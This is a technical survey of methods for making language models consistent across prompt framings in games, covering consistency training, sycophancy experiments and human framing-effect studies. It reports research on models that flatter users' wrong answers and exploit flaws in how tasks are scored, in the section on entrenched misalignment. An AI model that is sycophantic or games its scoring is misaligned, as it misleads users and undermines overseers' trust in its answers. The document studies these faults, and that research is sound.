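A robot that ignores its instructions is unaffected by rewording. To rule this out, Li and colleagues gave the robot the instruction for a *different* task and counted how often it still completed the original one. They define the share of success that depends on the instruction as

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction.

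The model trained on paraphrases succeeded 81.6% of the time with the right instruction and 2.8% with the wrong one, a share of 97%, the same as before the extra training. It had therefore become robust while its success still depended on its instructions.

A stronger version of the model, OpenVLA-OFT, gave a very different result on tasks where the scene revealed which object to pick up. It succeeded 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so only about 2% of its success depended on the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered its success rate by just 1.6 points, but this is weak evidence of how well it understands paraphrases. On another set of tasks, where only the instruction identified the goal, the same model never succeeded with the wrong instruction. Rewording lowered its success rate there by 10.4 points, and training on paraphrases removed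 that loss.

A designer can run the same test with a matrix game by keeping the story and labels but replacing the payoffs with those of a game that has a different best response. If the model's choice doesn't change, the model was relying on the framing or on a fixed habit.

### What changes when there are other players

These results apply most directly to games where the prompt states the opponent's strategy. The best response is then as definite as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the designer can vary labels, templates and stories without changing it. It is less certain that the results apply to varying the model's own persona. A carpenter persona shouldn't affect the choice, but "you are cooperative" may be an instruction about what to aim for. If the reward counts only the model's own points, training with random personas would teach the model to ignore that instruction.

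If the prompt doesn't state the other player's strategy, a description of that player may be the only clue to it. In the one-round Stag Hunt discussed under domain randomization, for example, cooperating is the best response only if the other player cooperates more than half the time. If players described as friends cooperate 80% of the time and players described as rivals 30%, the best response is to cooperate with friends but not with rivals. By contrast, a robot should act the same way on two accurate paraphrases of an instruction.

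The training opponents also affect which styles survive. In mathematics, a style that leads to correct reasoning is useful whoever reads the answer, but in the Stag Hunt, a trusting style earns more with the friends and a cautious one with the rivals. If a designer draws a random persona for every game but always uses reluctant opponents, the filter that Oh and colleagues describe would favour caution under every persona. The model would look robust to personas but still play badly with willing partners. Training therefore needs varied opponents as well as varied personas, and the prompt or the history of play must contain enough information to tell the opponents apart.

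A version of the robot test can check whether the model uses that information. The designer keeps the payoffs and framing fixed and lowers the stated chance that the other player will cooperate from 80% to 30%. If the model cooperates in 90% of games before the change and 15% after, the share of its correct choices that depends on the other player is (90 − 15)/90, or 83%. A model that always cooperates would score zero, even though it plays consistently across framings.

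## Consistency training: penalizing different answers to paired prompts

With framing randomization, a model that follows an uninformative cue gets less reward and gradually stops following it. *Consistency training* instead trains the model directly to respond alike to two versions of a prompt, one with a cue that should not matter and one without it. The model's response to one version is the target for the other, so the method needs no reward or answer key.

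Researchers have used the method mainly against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. The cue is typically a line such as "I think the answer is B", which can change a model's choice much as framing a game as a story about friends can.

### Matching the answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version that works on the model's written output. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) has three steps:

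1. Give the model a question without the cue and record its response y, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a random answer option.
3. Train the model to produce y when the cue is present.

If π₀ is the original model and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the response, the loss is

L = −E[Σₜ log π(yₜ | prompt with cue, earlier tokens of y)], with y drawn from π₀(· | prompt without cue).

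Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs in which the cue was always a user suggesting an answer. They tested it on other sets of questions and on eight other kinds of cue. They also trained a control model on its own answers to uncued questions. Most rows below show how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt points to it. Rows marked with an asterisk show how often it changes its answer.

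| Cue | Before | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?"* | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options swapped* | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training on one cue therefore helped with several others. The reduction on untrained cues was 37% when training used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, but only 20% when it used a single wording.

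The failure with swapped options might also occur in games. Chua and colleagues suggest that the effect of order is harder to correct because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore. Relabeling or reordering a game's actions doesn't add any text either.

### Matching the internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, or *activations*, for each token. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) makes the activations for the cued prompt resemble those for the uncued one:

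L = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(prompt with cue) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(prompt without cue)‖².

Here hₜ,ₗ is the activation at token t and layer l, and h⁰ is the same activation in the fixed original model. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the uncued prompt into the model while it read the cued one. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

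The table shows how often each trained model avoided the wrong suggestion, with its accuracy on the same general-knowledge test without suggestions in brackets.

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 64.0% (58.6%) | 61.7% (61.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 82.4% (77.7%) | 80.0% (78.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 73.3% (66.5%) | 74.0% (66.0%) |
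| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 79.5% (82.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 86.7% (87.8%) | 89.2% (89.1%) |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered without written reasoning in these tests, had less room to improve. BCT improved it by about three points, while ACT's improvement was within the margin of error and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

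The source of the target answers also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead of its own, it avoided wrong suggestions only 81.4% of the time and its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

BCT is easier to adapt to relabelled games than ACT. Suppose the model answers "Square" when the labels are Circle and Square, and the second prompt calls the same actions Cooperate and Defect. The designer has to replace "Square" with "Defect" throughout the target, including the written reasoning. The maps that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use to define payoff equivalence provide this translation. ACT has no translation step, so it would push the model towards the internal state that produces "Square", which is not an option in the second prompt. ACT makes more sense when the second prompt only adds a story before an unchanged payoff table.

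### Which framing supplies the answer

Unlike a multiple-choice question, which has a natural uncued version, a game always comes in some framing. Suppose a model plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section and cooperates 10% of the time with the labels Circle and Square, but 90% of the time in a story about two friends. The table shows what different kinds of training would produce if each fully succeeded. Cooperating always earns one point less than defecting, so the average loss in points equals the cooperation rate.

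| Training | Cooperation, shapes | Cooperation, friends | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Copy the answer from the shapes prompt | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Copy the answer from the friends prompt | 90% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Move both answers equally towards each other | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reward points in both framings | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All three kinds of consistency training produce a perfectly invariant policy, but one of them nearly doubles the loss. The designer determines the outcome by choosing which prompt to treat as clean.

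The neutral framing is a sensible source of target answers, but the model's neutral answers can be wrong. Llama-3-70B failed all of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's neutrally labelled random games, so training it to copy its neutral answers would mostly spread mistakes. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency methods assume good behaviour on the clean prompt, and in some experiments they kept only examples that met this condition. A designer could similarly keep only games where the model's neutral answer is a best response. But a designer who can check that can also reward best responses directly, and could then train on the games the model gets wrong too.

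Consistency training has more to offer where the reward doesn't favor one action over another. For example, after an opponent defects, Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward doesn't penalize a model for cooperating 80% of the time under one labelling and 30% under another. Training on that reward alone doesn't correct the difference, but adding a penalty on it does. Consistency training also has more to offer in long repeated games, where the designer may have no practical way to compute the best response.

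The consistency penalty can also remove a useful convention. In the coordination game with the labels J and F, a policy that is consistent when the labels are swapped must choose each label equally often, so players who had always both chosen J would match only half the time. Random labels that both players share would not disrupt this convention.

### Helpful cues lose as much weight as misleading ones

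*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) tested whether consistency training teaches models to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. Earlier evaluations of these methods had used only cues that pointed to wrong answers, although a user's suggestion is sometimes right.

They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. The first two were BCT and ACT. The third was attention consistency training (AttCT), which Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* to match the model's attention across the two prompts. The fourth, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option as often with the cue as without it. Every training cue was a suggestion placed before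 the question, and about 20% of the suggestions were correct.

The table covers questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue. It shows how often they chose the suggested option before and after training, both when the suggestion was correct and when it was another wrong option.

| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
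| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

This is a hard test, because a model that can't answer a question has little basis for judging a suggestion about it. Gupta and colleagues also used a test that a model could pass by following suggestions only when it is unsure. They measured how much each method reduced helpful influence, where a correct suggestion fixes an answer the model would otherwise get wrong, and harmful influence, where a wrong suggestion spoils an answer it would otherwise get right. To count as selective, a method had to reduce helpful influence by at most half as much as harmful influence. Every method reduced helpful influence more than harmful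 influence. The reduction was 1.1 to 1.3 times as large on Gemma, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as large on Llama for all methods except BCT, which barely reduced harmful influence there.

The losses follow from the objective, since a model can minimize the training loss in all four methods by completely ignoring the cue. Even when the suggestion was right, BCT trained the model toward its own uncued answer, which for Gemma disagreed with the suggestion in 144 of 239 cases.

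By contrast, Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers whether the added claim was right or wrong, and their model kept its performance when the claim was right. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as a sign that models may still benefit from correct cues if the training objective doesn't reward ignoring them, but they did not include the method in their own comparison.

The effect of training also depended on where the suggestion appeared. On Llama, ACT removed 93% of the harmful influence of suggestions placed before the question, as in training, but only 7% when they came at the end of the prompt. BCT removed 72% at the start but increased the influence at the end. RMCT removed 97% at the start and 62% at the end. A designer who always puts the story before the payoff table in training could therefore get a model that still follows a story placed after it.

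A few attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, still accounted for most of the remaining errors. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they take without the cue, 60% to 91% of the errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. Consistency training seems to have weakened the mechanism by which the cue affects the answer without removing it.

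### Changing the targets and positions

Gupta and colleagues tried several changes to BCT. Two of them altered the target answers:

- *Bayes-BCT* shifts the model's uncued answer towards the suggestion, as if suggestions were right with a fixed probability. This should make an unsure model follow the suggestion and a confident one keep its answer.
- *Gold-gated BCT* uses the answer key. It keeps correct targets, corrects a wrong target if the suggestion is right, and discards the remaining examples.

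*Position-diverse BCT* instead places suggestions at four different points in the prompt. The table gives the results for Gemma, with the assumed reliability in Bayes-BCT set to 80%. The middle columns show how far the influence of correct and wrong suggestions fell, in percentage points. The last column shows the share of harmful influence removed for suggestions at the end of the prompt.

| Training | Helpful influence lost | Harmful influence lost | Harmful influence removed at the end |
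|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38 | 30 | 18% |
| Bayes-BCT | 28 | 19 | 8% |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24 | 23 | 4% |
| Position-diverse BCT | 67 | 53 | 93% |
| Own answers, no cues (control) | 17 | 16 | – |

Neither change to the targets made the model selective, and both mostly weakened the training as a whole. Varying the position worked well for its purpose, but it also made the model ignore correct suggestions in more places. On Llama, it roughly halved the benefit at the start of the prompt. In the control, further training on the model's own answers was enough to produce much of BCT's effect on Gemma, but it made Llama follow suggestions more.

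These experiments used two small models that answered with a single letter, without written reasoning. A larger model that reasons first might judge suggestions better. In games, the model can also often use the payoff table to check whether a suggested action is good. But the table may contain nothing to confirm a cue about how the *other player* will behave, and consistency training would suppress that cue along with the irrelevant ones. The next section discusses the separate problem of deciding which cues to keep.

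### When the model already has the bad habit

The choice of target matters most when the model's usual behaviour is already wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods. The sycophantic models, for example, were trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, but tested on problems in which the user's answer was wrong.

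The table shows how ACT and BCT changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points. The brackets show the share of 20 runs that improved.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow training | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Relying on a spurious cue | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

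Sycophancy increased under both methods, though the change was not statistically significant for BCT. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress faults that vary with the prompt and strengthen stable ones. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' initial behavior, because ordinary models usually answer uncued questions without sycophancy, while these models' uncued answers were often sycophantic.

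That explanation is incomplete, because Africa and Mani's example of an uncued prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no user opinion to agree with. The model may have carried over the general style of praise and confirmation that they observed in the sycophantic answers, but they did not isolate this as the cause.

The effect was also much weaker in models already trained to follow instructions. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose on average by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

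The spurious-cue experiment is the closest analogue to action labels. In those models' training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have particular ratings, and the test reversed the pattern. ACT and BCT changed the models' reliance on the cue in opposite directions, but neither change was significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect consistency training alone to undo a habit like choosing "action2".

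### Consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless train for consistency much more widely. Ordinary training judges each answer separately, and a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer to the same question from a user with different views. They propose a function φ that scores the answers to related prompts *together*, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximizes

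ordinary objective + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are the prompts, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and λ sets the weight of consistency. Prompt-Invariant RLVR, from the previous section, similarly combines a reward with a consistency penalty.

The framework covers both invariance, which a new story calls for, and equivariance, which new labels call for.

Games that require randomizing need a different φ from the simple one that scores 0 when two answers match and −1 when they differ. In matching pennies, a model that plays heads half of the time under both framings is invariant, but two sampled answers will differ half of the time, so it scores −0.5 on average. A model that always plays heads scores 0, although any opponent who notices can exploit it. The penalty should therefore compare the action probabilities under the two framings, as the Jensen–Shannon measure does, rather than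 sampled answers.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a consistency test with useless answers, so they keep the ordinary objective. In games, that objective can be the payoff, but the result also depends on how the designer sets the target. Suppose that in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma the target is a frozen answer, "always cooperate". If the model cooperates with probability c, it loses c points on average and incurs a BCT penalty of −λ log c. The sum, c − λ log c, is lowest at c = λ, so with λ = 0.2 the model would keep cooperating 20% of the time. If the penalty instead compares the model's *current* answers in the two framings, defecting in both earns the most points and incurs no penalty.

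A designer still has to decide which prompts to pair. Pres and colleagues expect this to be easier than writing correct answers, and suggest that language models could do much of it. But in Li and colleagues' robot experiments, a language model approved many paraphrases that a human reviewer later judged to have changed the task. Lorè and Heydari's executive and friendship prompts share a payoff matrix but set different goals, so training a model to answer both the same way would teach it to ignore an explicit instruction.

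## Which parts of a description should still matter

Randomizing a cue makes it meaningless in the training games, even if it means something elsewhere. If a designer attaches the word "friend" to trusting and suspicious partners equally often, the model learns that friends are no more trusting than anyone else. Because randomizing a cue doesn't reveal whether it means anything outside training, the designer has to decide beforehand which parts of a description to randomize.

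### A criterion

A reasonable rule is that a model can ignore a part of the framing if, once the prompt states the payoffs, that part adds no information about any of the following:

- the true stakes, including those for people outside the game
- what the other players will do
- what the people the model acts for want

Let x be the part in question and z the rest of the prompt, including the payoffs. Let u be the true consequences of each outcome, b the other players' behaviour and w the wishes of the people the model acts for. The model can ignore x if

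P(u, b, w | x, z) = P(u, b, w | z).

Each action then has the same expected value whether or not the model takes x into account, so the best action stays the same.

In game theory, the payoff numbers already include everything a player cares about, so a story adds nothing to them. But in a prompt, payoffs are usually points, dollars or years in prison, and the story may show how much these matter compared with other things. A designer who wants the numbers alone to determine the right choice has to state in the prompt that points are the only goal.

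Whether a label should matter depends on whether both players see the same labels. A player can't use the label J to predict the choice of a partner who sees different labels. If both players see the same labels, J can become a focal point and help each predict the other's choice.

### When a belief about the partner should change the choice

Consider a Stag Hunt with these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

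| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player chooses Stag with probability p, Stag earns 4p points on average and Hare earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Stag is better when p is above 0.5.

Suppose a story about old friends raises a player's estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.4, Hare earns 1.8 and Stag 1.6. At 0.7, Stag earns 2.8 and Hare 2.4. If the estimate is accurate, the player is right to switch from Hare to Stag, although the payoff table is the same. A story that raised the estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 would be just as informative but shouldn't change the choice.

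A prompt that names the partner can provide this kind of information. *GT-HarmBench*, a set of games in realistic scenarios, includes 317 Stag Hunts that language models played against copies of themselves. The published totals imply that Grok 4.1 Fast chose Stag roughly 36% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B roughly 88%. With the payoffs above, a player should choose Hare against a partner that plays like Grok and Stag against one that plays like Llama.

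In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant, so no such estimate matters to a player who wants only points. The story about old friends may be very informative about the partner and still be irrelevant to the choice. Meeting the criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a cue to be safe to ignore, since a cue that fails it may still have no bearing on a particular decision.

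The story can matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing the player's goal. With the payoffs from the first section, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player three more, whatever the other player does. If the player values each of the other's points at w of their own, cooperating is better when w is above one third. A person might well value a friend's points that much, but a model should do so only if the people it acts for would want it to.

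### Cases

The table applies the criterion to some common parts of a description.

| Part of the description | Safe to ignore if | Worth using if |
|---|---|---|
| Action names and their order | The payoffs identify the best action | Several actions are equally good and both players see the same names or order |
| Units | The same amount appears in a different notation | The unit changes the size of the stakes compared with something outside the game |
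| "Friend" or "rival" | The best action is the same against both | The word changes the likely behaviour of the partner, or how much the partner's result should count |
| A named institution | The payoffs already include its penalties and the players don't follow its norms | Its rules change the payoffs, or its members behave differently |
| Harm to outsiders | The payoffs already include it | The payoffs leave it out |
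| Instructions about whom to favour | They come from someone the model doesn't act for | They come from the people it acts for |

The order of options can help models coordinate, even though it seems to be the clearest case of a meaningless cue. In 180 coordination scenarios with stated payoffs, the models in *GT-HarmBench* matched 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice. When the researchers shuffled the options, the match rate fell by 10.5 percentage points, evidently because the models had relied partly on position.

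"$4" and "400 cents" should lead to the same choice. Multiplying all the players' payoffs by 1,000, so that $4 becomes $4,000, also doesn't change the best responses of a player who maximizes expected money, but it can matter if one action harms a bystander. A fixed $50 loss to the bystander outweighs a gain of $1 but not a gain of $1,000.

Institutions can change a game's payoffs. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma belong to a trade association that fines every defector two points, and the payoff table leaves out the fine. Defecting then earns 2 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0, so cooperation is now dominant. A model that relied only on the table and ignored the association's name would choose the wrong action.

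People also have habits tied to particular institutions. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that Orma people in Kenya, asked to play a public goods game, identified it as a "harambee", a local institution in which people contribute to the welfare of the group. Someone who knew how the Orma treat a harambee would predict these players' behavior better than someone who knew only the payoffs.

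Harm to outsiders can make cooperation the worse outcome. Suppose two firms "cooperate" by keeping prices high, and their customers lose five points in total. With the payoffs from the first section, mutual cooperation gives everyone combined 6 − 5 = 1 point, while mutual defection gives 2. Training that always rewarded the highest total for the two players would teach the model to collude, because the customers appear only in the description.

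Instructions about whom to favour should nearly always matter, but the model has to check who gave them. It should treat "Maximize the joint total" as a goal when the user writes it, but only as evidence about what the opponent wants when the opponent writes it.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

People respond strongly to some descriptions, and researchers have tried to work out whether this is because of what they expect of others or what they want themselves. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 American students play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Half heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game". Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the "Community Game", according to the review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate,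 but their predictions failed to separate cooperators from defectors, and they underestimated the effect of the name.

Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ruled out effects of repeated play by having 448 players play a single round. Calling the game the "Community Game" rather than the "Stock Market Game" still raised cooperation by 18.5 points.

Ellingsen and colleagues also ran a version in which one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. The second player doesn't have to guess what the first will do, so the game's name should still affect the second player's choice if it makes people care more about each other, but not if it only changes their expectations. The researchers found no effect of the name in the sequential game and concluded that such names change beliefs rather than preferences. The test is cleanest for second movers, since first movers still have to guess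 how the other player will respond.

This conclusion is consistent with the point above that no belief about the partner could justify cooperating in a single round. That point assumes purely selfish players, and many people are not purely selfish. Suppose a player who finishes ahead feels half of the gap as a loss. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 − ½ × 4 = 2, and the game becomes the Stag Hunt from the first section. Such a player should cooperate if the other player is more than 50% likely to do so, and anything that raises this estimate can change the choice.

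Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, describe how a game's name can change what players think others expect of them, which changes the behavior of people who dislike letting others down. In one-shot public goods games, they found that framing affected players' beliefs about what others would contribute and what others expected, and that contributions followed those beliefs. A framing effect can therefore come from players with consistent preferences whose beliefs have changed.

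#### How reliable the effect is

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists eleven experiments, with reported effects ranging from 34.6 points in favour of the more cooperative-sounding name to 8.9 points against it. The effect is generally weaker in public goods games than in two-player dilemmas.

The same paper reports a new experiment with 188 participants in Zurich. Each received 20 points and could put any number of them into a group account. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among four players, so each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the person who gave it. Participants played once, and later played ten rounds in changing groups. The table shows average contributions and what participants expected the others to give.

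| Name of the game | Single round | Ten rounds | Expected from others, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Game | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Environment Game | 11.9 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Game | 10.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street Game | 11.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

The names made no significant difference in the single round, but over ten rounds people gave much more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. The difference came mainly from participants whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial. Their giving fell from 76% of their points to 67% in the Community Game, and from 49% to 29% in the Wall Street Game.

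Participants also stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, so they didn't have to guess what the others would do. In these answers, the Wall Street group was slightly more generous than the Community group. This fits the view that the name "Community" doesn't make people more willing to cooperate when they know what others will do. But the experiment included only two sessions under each name, and participants in a session influenced one another, so one unusually cooperative session could account for much of the ten-round result.

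*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite effect in another repeated game, with higher contributions under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs about each other. A model that had learned "Community means cooperation" as a fixed rule would have predicted these players' behavior incorrectly.

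#### Framing without a partner to predict

A *dictator game* tests preferences more directly, because one person divides some money and the other has no choice. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz compared instructions about giving with instructions about taking. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not change behaviour in the dictator game, which again suggests that wording affects behaviour mainly by changing beliefs.

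Other dictator experiments did find an effect. In *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, small differences in standard instructions changed whether students saw the task as dividing shared money or giving away their own. Receivers got an average of 52% in the first case and 35% in the second. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which presenting the transfer as a tax affected American participants' choices.

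Who owns the money can be part of the stakes. If a user asks a model to divide an inheritance, the model should treat "your brother's half" differently from "your savings", even if the amounts are equal. The dictator experiments are harder to interpret because the money was the same in every version and only the impression of ownership changed.

For a language model, the human evidence mostly supports using names to predict *people*. If 45% of players would choose Stag under a neutral name and a friendlier one raised this by 18.5 points, the share would pass 50% and the model should switch to Stag. The name is no help in predicting people who don't see it, such as a partner who reads "Experiment 4" in the instructions while the model reads "Community Game" in its prompt. The evidence also gives a model that maximizes its own points no reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's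 Dilemma, where people cooperated out of concern for fairness.

Action names may have similar effects, judging by the title of *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*. If a designer relabels "Cooperate" as "Square" for the model but not for its human partner, this changes what the model knows about that partner.

### Stated payoffs in realistic scenarios

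*GT-HarmBench* shows how hard it can be to separate a framing effect from a sensible response to the stakes. It contains 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a public list of AI risks, based on six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The basic version explains in words, without numbers, which outcomes are better for each side.

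Adding the numerical payoffs raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered by 10.6 points the share of choices that maximized the two players' combined payoff. That share fell by 15 to 30 points in several GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers suggest that the numbers trigger more self-interested reasoning. If the numbers only repeat information already in the story, this effect is a fault under the criterion. But they can also add information. The story ranks the outcomes, which is enough for a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a player who gives some weight to the other side needs to know how much each side gains or loses. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could state the sizes of the gains and losses in words in one version and in figures in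 another.

Removing the story had a much larger effect. When Claude 4.5 Opus saw only a payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", its rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemmas fell from 98% to zero. This change is easier to defend, because the table mentions no civilians and defecting is the standard answer when only points matter. Together, the two results suggest that the model responded to the stakes in the story, but they don't show whether it weighed them well or just reacted to alarming words.

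In the Stag Hunt, removing the story had opposite effects on two models. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the better outcome in 70% of games with the story and 90% without it, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84% to 22%. Neither version included definite information about the partner. A designer who randomized stories to make these models consistent would first have to decide which of each model's two rates was right, and that depends on the partner.

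*GT-HarmBench* measures welfare by adding up the two players' payoffs, so its "best" outcome in the price-fixing example would be the collusive one. Training on this measure would protect bystanders only where their interests happen to match the players'.

### What happens when a method suppresses framing in general

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make models less sensitive to framing in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal roles. These are decisions by a single person rather than games. The researchers rewrote 24,070 two-option problems in three ways meant to preserve the facts. One version emphasized particular values, such as safety or free expression. Another described one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. The third made one option more vivid. Each rewrite favoured the option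 the model had not originally chosen.

Despite the paper's interest in alignment, Hwang and colleagues didn't train any model weights. Their method, VALIGN, intervenes while the model reads the prompt:

1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to follow its core values.
2. The program adds a direction to the model's internal state, taken from its answer to a question about what values guide its decisions.
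3. The program removes the four directions along which changes in time and vividness had moved the internal state most.

The table shows how often framing changed the models' decisions, with and without VALIGN. The last two columns show how the method changed accuracy on framed role-conflict problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Changed decisions, before | Changed decisions, after | Accuracy, value framing | Accuracy, time framing |
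|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | −7.9 | −14.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | −18.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | +5.6 | +16.5 |

VALIGN made all three models more stable, whereas instructing Llama to evaluate objectively raised its rate of changed decisions to 50.7%. With VALIGN, Llama became the most stable of the three but lost accuracy on role conflicts. Hwang and colleagues suggest that these problems require a model to weigh how strong each obligation is, and that steering it towards its own general values may interfere. On one set of triage problems, however, VALIGN raised accuracy in every case, by up to 8.2 points.

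Some of the original changes in decisions were ordinary instability. Llama changed its decision in about 18% to 23% of cases when Hwang and colleagues only paraphrased the text, and the vivid rewrites had no more effect than paraphrasing.

On the triage problems, the time framing changed Llama's decisions 79% of the time, compared with 42% for paraphrases. But the timing of a consequence is often part of what is at stake. A doctor who reads that one patient will deteriorate right now and another over several months should treat the first one sooner. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to keep the same types of consequences and change only how near they seemed, but in triage, that change alone may create a different problem. A method that removes sensitivity to time from the model's internal state could remove a doctor's most useful information.

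### Training a model to be selective

Framing randomization can preserve useful cues if the designer randomizes only the others. The cues to keep must go on predicting something that affects the reward. A generator could do this in four steps:

1. Draw the facts that matter, such as the partner's strategy, any harm to outsiders and the goal.
2. Describe these facts in the prompt, directly or through cues that make them more likely.
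3. Draw the labels, order, notation and topic independently of those facts.
4. Score the model's choice by the partner's actual move, the harm it causes and the goal in the instruction.

If the score includes only the payoff matrix, the model learns to ignore effects on bystanders. It also learns to ignore stated goals if the score doesn't depend on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "maximize your own points" calls for defecting and "maximize the joint total" calls for cooperating. If both instructions appear with the same payoffs and stories, and the score depends on which one was given, the model has to use the instruction to score well.

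#### How reliable a useful cue should be

In a version of the earlier Stag Hunt, half of the partners choose Stag 70% of the time and the other half 40%. The prompt labels each partner a "friend" or a "rival". The correct label is "friend" for the first type and "rival" for the second, and the prompt gives the correct label with probability r. A partner labeled "friend" therefore chooses Stag with probability 0.4 + 0.3r, and one labeled "rival" with probability 0.7 − 0.3r.

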